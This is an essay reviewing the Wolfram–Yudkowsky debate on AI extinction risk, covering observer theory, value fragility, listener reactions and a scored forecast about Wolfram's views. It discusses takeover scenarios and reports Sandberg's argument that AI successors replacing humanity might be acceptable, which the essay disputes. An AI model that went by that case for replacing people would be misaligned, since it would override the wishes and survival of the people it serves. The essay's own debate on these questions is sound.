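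Wolfram's *Observer Theory* explains why he thinks physics depends on the observer. Huge numbers of molecules hit a piston in a cylinder of gas, but the piston moves as one rigid object, so it registers only their total effect, the pressure. Countless arrangements of molecules give the same pressure, and the piston responds to them all in the same way. Wolfram calls this "equivalencing". He thinks that eyes, brains and the words of a language do it too, and that the laws people discover describe what is left afterward.

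Wolfram also supposes that everything that exists is part of the "ruliad", the limit of all possible computations, and that observers sample a tiny part of it. He says his project seems able to derive general relativity, quantum mechanics and the law that disorder increases from just two features of human observers: their minds can do only a limited amount of computation, and they believe they persist through time. The gas example is ordinary physics, but the derivation from the ruliad is Wolfram's own research programme and much more speculative.

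The example of a mind that thinks a million times faster doesn't depend on the ruliad. Suppose a person takes a thirtieth of a second to register a scene. Light could cross a ten-metre room about a million times in that period, so the person seems to see the whole room at once. The faster mind would register a scene in about 33 billionths of a second, in which light crosses the room only once. It would always see the far wall as it was at an earlier moment than the near one, and it might have no use for the idea of "the room as it is now". Its physics could be correct but built on quite different concepts.

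Whether people are alive or dead still wouldn't be a matter of perspective. As the listener replied, the human description of the world is enough to settle that, whatever the machine's description leaves out.

An AI's alien physics would give Yudkowsky another reason to worry about safety if Wolfram is right about observers. If nothing in the AI's description of the world corresponded to a person, it could not easily follow an instruction to protect people, even if it were willing to. A commenter under *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* lists translation between human concepts and an AI's among the problems researchers would have to solve to build a safe AI by hand.

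Observer theory also weakens the complaint that a special concern for humans is unscientific. In a livestream on 15 May 2026, Wolfram described science as a bridge between everything that is going on and the "thin set of things" that human minds can understand. On that account, physics is already fitted to its human observers, and Wolfram doesn't count this against it, so it would be odd to count it against ethics.

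### What Yudkowsky wants to preserve

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that what people value has many parts and that losing just one can ruin the result. A mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. He concludes that a future whose values don't descend in detail from human ones would contain almost nothing of worth. He thinks people who expect such a future to be strange and beautiful forget that beautiful things mostly come about because some mind wants them.

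Yudkowsky and Soares object to AI replacing humanity, but they don't require successors to be human. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, they say that they have "broad cosmopolitan values", which they expect AIs not to fulfil, and they regard that as a great tragedy. They are answering people who ask what makes humans so special, or whether it might be best for a more advanced species to take over. They count some top AI researchers and executives among those who find replacement acceptable.

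Yudkowsky's argument does not rely on physics to show that people matter. He starts from what he cares about and asks what would bring it about or destroy it. The argument is weakest where it claims that almost any departure from human values would ruin the future. The boredom example supports only the narrower claim that leaving out some values would. People with rather different values already recognise a good deal of worth in one another's lives.

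### The case for successors

The futurist Anders Sandberg argued the other side in an online debate with Yudkowsky. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reported the debate in January, and a summary on the site Stellar Moments appears to describe the same event. Sandberg pointed out that humans descend from something very like paperclip maximisers. Early single-celled organisms did little but copy themselves, and natural selection rewards only the spread of genes. Yet selection "totally lost control" of humans, who came to care about many other things. An AI might likewise give rise to successors much richer than anything its training aimed at.

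Yudkowsky uses the same history to warn that trained systems will not want what their makers wanted. Sandberg in effect replies that everything people value came into existence this way. In the strongest version of the argument, preferring our own species would also be mere prejudice if the successors were conscious, far more numerous than us and living better lives.

According to Stellar Moments, Sandberg was countering Yudkowsky's earlier point that an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, will treat you just as an AI with a single objective would. Bill Gates wants many different things, but he isn't going to give you a billion dollars. Yudkowsky's point is a good answer to anyone who hopes that a complicated AI would spare people, but it doesn't address Sandberg's suggestion that the successors might be worth having even if people weren't spared.

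Yudkowsky did not accept the comparison with evolution, and there is a good reason to resist it. People approve of what evolution produced because they judge it by values that evolution gave them. Judged by reproductive success, the only thing selection ever rewarded, a species that invents contraception is a failure. If AI replaced humanity, people would be in the position of selection, whose "aim" got lost, rather than that of its offspring. The successors might be delighted with the resulting world, but a paperclip maximiser might be delighted with its own, so their approval would not show that the outcome was good.

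Sandberg could answer that some of what people value, such as curiosity or affection, might arise again in any sufficiently complex mind. That is possible, but it is a prediction about what training produces, and one lucky case is weak evidence for it. Even if the prediction came true, it would only be a reason to let such minds exist. It wouldn't justify letting them kill everybody first, since the world might have room for both them and humans.

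Someone who opposes replacing humanity can simply appeal to what people now alive want. Overruling those people for the sake of better successors would require a ranking of outcomes that they ought to accept even against their own wishes. If Wolfram's argument is sound, science cannot supply such a ranking.

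## Did the two men understand each other, and how was the exchange received?

Listeners complained most about the first hour or two, which covered consciousness, ethics and the nature of truth. Most who wrote about the exchange thought it improved after that, but they disagreed about why it had begun badly. Some said Wolfram was being difficult or hadn't done the reading. Others thought he was treating an unfamiliar argument as a scientist should.

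### What listeners thought

*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, on LessWrong, is the longest review. Its writer expects powerful AI to kill everyone and has a special interest in fundamental physics, so the pairing suited them well, but they still found the first hour very frustrating. In the second hour, Wolfram started asking questions relevant to the danger, and the reviewer began to enjoy hearing two clever people try to understand each other. The reviewer acknowledged that the digressions might have been necessary to get there.

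The same listener preferred this conversation to one Yudkowsky had a few years earlier with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who knew Yudkowsky's ideas far better than Wolfram did. As the listener understood him, Ngo thought people could train an AI only to make predictions and then safely act on them. The listener saw little difference between an AI that causes harm directly and one that tells people what to do and has them do it. The listener found Wolfram more interesting because he tried to work out where strange goals would come from.

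After four hours, the listener still did not know why Yudkowsky is even more pessimistic than they are, which was what they most wanted to learn. They expect disaster mainly because people are bad at building software to specification. They suspected that Yudkowsky would still expect it if programmers always wrote exactly what they meant. A commenter offered to bet that he would not, provided that people understood the algorithms deeply enough to keep improving them with confidence. The listener and the commenter had both followed Yudkowsky's work but disagreed about his view on a basic question, so the conversation can't have explained his position very well.

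Bill Benzon, who writes the blog New Savanna, had expected the two men mostly to talk past each other. He heard some of that, but thought that whenever it began they worked hard to understand each other. In his view they really engaged with each other in the parts on goals and inner optimisers, which start at 2:50. The LessWrong listener puts that point much earlier. Benzon found it hard to recommend all four hours, and thought that someone could write up the material on computation and AI risk in about 2,000 words.

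Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly round-up of AI news, skipped the recording on the advice of people on Twitter. He wrote that, by all accounts, the two men had a real debate in good faith. He relied on Tenobrus's live notes and gathered from them that Wolfram had been extremely pedantic, though out of real curiosity. He also reprinted a post by a listener called frc, who thought Yudkowsky was obviously right and said one could feel Wolfram recoil from the conclusion and reach for philosophical dead ends. Mowshowitz added that he had found this post only because Yudkowsky had shared it.

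Jonas Hallgren, who had spent at least ten hours studying Wolfram's view of the world, thinks physicists like Wolfram get caught up in their own picture of what exists. As Hallgren explains Wolfram's picture, what an agent can predict depends on its speed relative to its surroundings, so different minds have different useful descriptions of the world and "general intelligence" becomes an odd idea. Hallgren thinks this is why Wolfram hardly engaged with the human point of view, or with questions about what ought to happen, in the first two hours. He also disagrees with Yudkowsky, because he believes well-organised groups of people might outcompete a single superintelligence.

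The harshest commenter under *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* called Wolfram "deliberately obtuse", compared him to a clever teenager, and complained that he kept returning to computational irreducibility when Yudkowsky's argument might not depend on it. But the commenter gave Yudkowsky some of the blame, for spending too long on contrived examples and for a style that doesn't persuade newcomers to his ideas. Another reader agreed that neither man was quick to correct the other's misreadings, though Yudkowsky did it better.

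A commenter on Mowshowitz's post who had watched the whole recording defended Wolfram, saying that he knowingly puts on a "scientific hat". According to the commenter, Wolfram may feel like agreeing with a claim but thinks he has a duty to pick it apart first, so he asks questions to learn, and they don't reveal what he believes.

The defence seems closer to the truth than the charge of obtuseness. Wolfram had been asking the same questions about purpose and intelligence for years, including in his 2016 talk on AI ethics, so he did not invent them to avoid Yudkowsky's conclusion. In the first hour he said he agreed "viscerally" that death is bad, then doubted it as science, which also fits the description of the hat. But even if his questions were sincere, an hour is a lot to spend on matters that would not change the answer.

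### What the participants said

Yudkowsky called it a fine conversation and was glad to have the chance to explain what it means to try for a goal. But he also wanted a conversation with a well-known scientist who would take for granted that the possible death of everyone on Earth, children included, is a "Big Deal". He wanted that scientist to press him on why credible people such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, seem to believe in the danger. Yudkowsky said he did not mean this as a criticism of Wolfram, who had asked the questions that interested him.

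The discussion of what experts think of the risk began more than four hours in and lasted less than three and a half minutes. Putting it first might have made the stakes clear to a wider audience. The two men would still have needed the harder discussion, because Hinton's opinion is a reason to investigate the danger but doesn't explain how it would arise.

Wolfram does not seem to have published a verdict on the debate, but two listeners described what he said at the end. One heard him say that he now understood Yudkowsky's point better and "could be convinced", and counted this as a partial concession. It is a small one, but more than many guests in public debates offer. The other noted that he said he could not process much of the discussion in real time.

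Machine Learning Street Talk did not pick a winner either. Its description calls Wolfram's approach "measured" and says he stressed the need to understand the fundamental nature of computational systems.

### Whose reactions survive

A stored copy of the episode's YouTube version, MLST's *YUDKOWSKY + WOLFRAM ON AI RISK*, shows 107,650 views, but this account includes written opinions from only about a dozen listeners. Most of them wrote on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded and whose regular readers know his arguments well. Readers who already accept those arguments are likely to hear a request for definitions as stalling.

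Opinions from the other side are mostly available only second-hand. One LessWrong commenter described posts by "e/acc" people (effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible) saying that Yudkowsky "got destroyed". The commenter was sure the posters hadn't watched any of the debate. Benzon's blog post is the main verdict from outside the forum, and one of the most favorable to Wolfram. A dozen opinions, most of them from one community, can show what annoyed that community but not who persuaded the ordinary viewer.

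### Did they talk past each other?

At least four times, the two men used the same word but were interested in different things:

| Word | What Yudkowsky meant | What Wolfram wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | Something that people would hate, such as everyone dying | Whether any abstract standard makes it bad |
| "Want" | Steering towards a result | Whether the word smuggles in human feelings |
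| "Smart" | Able to reach its ends in many domains | How sophisticated a system's computation is |
| "Physics" | How the world works, whatever anyone believes | How the laws depend on who is observing |

Some of these disputes mattered little. In the exchange about quarks, both men were right. Wolfram said that the mass physicists assign to a quark changes with the energy at which they probe it, and Yudkowsky said that the universe runs on quarks whatever anyone thinks. Neither point affects whether an AI would kill people. The dispute over "bad" could also have ended quickly, because both men would rather humanity survived.

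The other two words were worth arguing about, because Yudkowsky's warning depends on an AI being smart in a way that storms are not, and on it continuing to steer towards an outcome nobody intended.

According to the harshest commenter, Yudkowsky grew frustrated towards the end and said, roughly, that he was telling Wolfram the forest was on fire and Wolfram was replying that they must first define fire. The comparison is fair when applied to Wolfram's questions about "bad", but not to his questions about "want". Anyone can see that a forest is burning without defining fire. Because nobody can yet see a superintelligence, the case for fearing one rests on an argument, and a listener is entitled to ask what its main terms mean.

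Wolfram shifted twice during the debate. He first worried that "want" was anthropomorphic, but later talked about steering towards goals and asked how dangerous an arbitrary goal would be. Yudkowsky cared about that question and could accept the way Wolfram phrased it. The second shift was Wolfram's concession at the end.

None of the listeners reports that Yudkowsky changed his mind. Perhaps he didn't, since he had heard most of the objections before. But listeners who already agreed with him had little reason to watch for a change, and they may have missed smaller adjustments in how he put his case.

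Wolfram's new understanding of "want" does not seem to have lasted. In an October 2025 livestream, a viewer asked him whether language models might be developing agency. Wolfram said he had just been discussing the question with a philosopher who had spent much of his life on it, and was not sure he knew a really good answer. He argued that a model doing something nobody prompted is not convincing evidence of "internal agency", because it may have learnt from its training data that people do such things. He then wondered whether humans are so different, since someone who holds a door open is probably following a convention they picked up from others.

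In Yudkowsky's account, the origin of the behaviour doesn't matter, because a system that learnt from people how to get round obstacles still gets round them. Wolfram was answering without preparation and did not mention Yudkowsky, so he may have had another sense of "agency" in mind. But he had spent more than twenty minutes of the recording on almost exactly this point, and eleven months later he answered as if it were still open.

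### Should Wolfram have read Yudkowsky first?

One commenter under *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* said that Wolfram had not "done the reading" and so was not a serious opponent for Yudkowsky. The commenter asked whether there were any debates with better-prepared optimists. Under Mowshowitz's post, the listener who had described the scientific hat argued about preparation at greater length with a reader whose job involves interviewing researchers, company founders and officials.

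The interviewer thought that anyone in that role should prepare before a four-hour public discussion with an expert. Wolfram could have skimmed the titles and summaries of Yudkowsky's main writings, or asked an AI for the highlights. The interviewer prepares in a similar way before every call, even if only for 15 minutes, so that neither side has to go over elementary points. They accepted that a debate held only to win needs less preparation, but thought a deep discussion needs more.

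The other listener feared that a norm like this would act as bureaucracy. Busy people would turn down invitations, the public would lose possibly worthwhile conversations, and nobody could say how much reading was enough. The listener also argued that viewers gain something from watching Wolfram think an argument through for the first time, which they would miss if two well-informed people started in the middle. The interviewer conceded that this was a good point about public discussions.

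The comparison with Ngo counts against the simplest version of the complaint, because Ngo had done the reading and the LessWrong listener found that conversation more frustrating. Wolfram's most useful contribution, the question about the whole space of goals, came out of his own work on simple programs, and he probably would not have reached it by spending a weekend on Yudkowsky's essays. Even so, with 15 minutes of preparation he could have learned that Yudkowsky uses "intelligence" and "wanting" in special senses, and so spared listeners much of the argument about those words.

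Wolfram might well agree. In the October 2025 livestream, he said that interviewing people can be a lot of work because doing it well takes preparation, and that he hopes people prepare before they interview him. The commenters asked for preparation only from Wolfram, and none of them asked how much of *A New Kind of Science* Yudkowsky had read, although Wolfram spent a good part of the conversation explaining ideas from it.

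### A forecast about Wolfram

One commenter on LessWrong thought that Wolfram's lack of preparation made the recording more informative. They had watched his face as he met some of the arguments for the first time, and said that it is hard to learn anything about people who are repeating settled opinions. From this they made a forecast for the next 18 months, which ran until about May 2026:

- There was a probability of 0.2 that Wolfram would publicly oppose letting ambitious frontier AI research continue.
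- There was a probability of 0.06 that he would become more optimistic about the AI project.
- Most likely he would go silent on the subject or keep asking questions without committing himself. This leaves 0.74.

The commenter considered 0.2 much higher than the figure for a typical 65-year-old of Wolfram's standing who did not specialise in AI. They rated Wolfram higher because he had said he could not process the discussion in real time. They took this to mean that he would spend weeks trying to reassure himself that AI would not kill his children, and might fail. They would have raised the figure to 0.5 if he had ever campaigned on a public issue such as drunk driving. Another commenter, who was more doubtful, thought Wolfram "sorta kinda" got the point at the end but did not expect him to call for a halt.

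Before the exchange, Wolfram was not very worried about AI. The Decoder's *GenAI is just advanced automation, not a panacea or an existential threat* summarises his interview with *Reason* magazine, in which he described AI mainly as another stage of automation.

Wolfram has said fairly little about extinction since the exchange. Between then and August 2026, he added one essay to *Future Perspectives*, the section of his website for essays about the future. *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (May 2025) imagines minds beyond human ones. In Faggella's undated interview about what might succeed humanity, *In a Sea of Complexity, Does a “Successor” Exist?*, Wolfram argues that the concepts of goodness, suffering and moral progress may not apply outside the present human context, which is close to what he told Yudkowsky in the first hour.

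Wolfram made his clearest statement about danger in the October 2025 livestream. He recalled that ChatGPT had surprised everybody, and said that after such a surprise people start to worry that everything will run away from them. He did not think this had happened or would happen, though he expected more surprises. He compared the hope of reaching human-level AI by spending trillions to a search for the philosopher's stone. He also told a story about a man who persuades a king to pay him for years to teach a horse to read, and who always needs a little more time.

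In the same livestream he treated the control of AI as ordinary engineering. He called language models a newly discovered "wild animal" that needs a harness. Since people can't see what goes wrong inside a model, he said, they have to build software around it that detects a wrong result and makes the model try again. This works for a travel booking but would not help with the kind of action Yudkowsky fears, one that nobody can undo.

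Wolfram's comments on regulation were narrower. In *Future of Science Technology QA January 2 2026 Transcript* (2026), he called a legal duty to label AI-generated pictures a "slippery and hopeless slope". He argued that nobody can draw the line where ordinary editing ends, giving the example of removing red eyes from photographs. This objection gives little indication of whether he would accept limits on frontier research.

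Judging by his published statements, Wolfram had not publicly opposed such research by the forecast's deadline. The topics listed for *Future of Science and Technology Q&A (May 15, 2026)* include life in virtual worlds, data centres in space and AI for verifying code, but not the risk of extinction. Viewers choose the questions, so one list is weak evidence of his views. Later that summer, he reissued his 2023 essay on AI and human history as an e-book. One chapter is called "So Will It End Badly?", but the publisher describes the deeper question as how people will evolve, not whether AI will replace them.

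*20岁拿下博士、答辩席坐着费曼的狂人*, a July 2026 article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), also describes Wolfram as the opposite of an AI doomer. It draws mostly on older interviews and retells a story from Joe Walker's podcast. ChatGPT had written some code in Wolfram's own programming language. He had looked it over and was about to run it on his computer when he realised the program could get into all his accounts, and stopped. He evidently takes some precautions with AI, even if he doesn't expect it to end human history.

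The forecast can therefore be scored, with some uncertainty about the middle category. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each outcome and the result, which is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. If Wolfram stayed where he was, the score is

0.2² + 0.06² + (1 − 0.74)² = 0.11.

Giving each outcome a probability of one third would have scored 0.67, so the forecaster did well. But someone could read Wolfram's remarks of October 2025 as more optimistic than "could be convinced", which would make the score 1.47, a very bad result. The "could be convinced" reading seems better. Wolfram had doubted the danger before he met Yudkowsky, and his doubts in October 2025 were largely about whether the AI project would succeed at all, which is an unusual form of optimism about it.

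One result is weak evidence that 0.2 was too high, because an event with that probability fails to happen four times out of five. The forecaster's boldest number was a probability of 0.88 that Wolfram would side with the people trying to stop AI if somebody forced him to choose and then gave him plenty of time to think. It can't be scored, because nobody has forced him to choose. Wolfram was calm in 2025 partly because he saw little evidence that language models would get much stronger, and the mathematical results of 2026 have given him a reason to reconsider.
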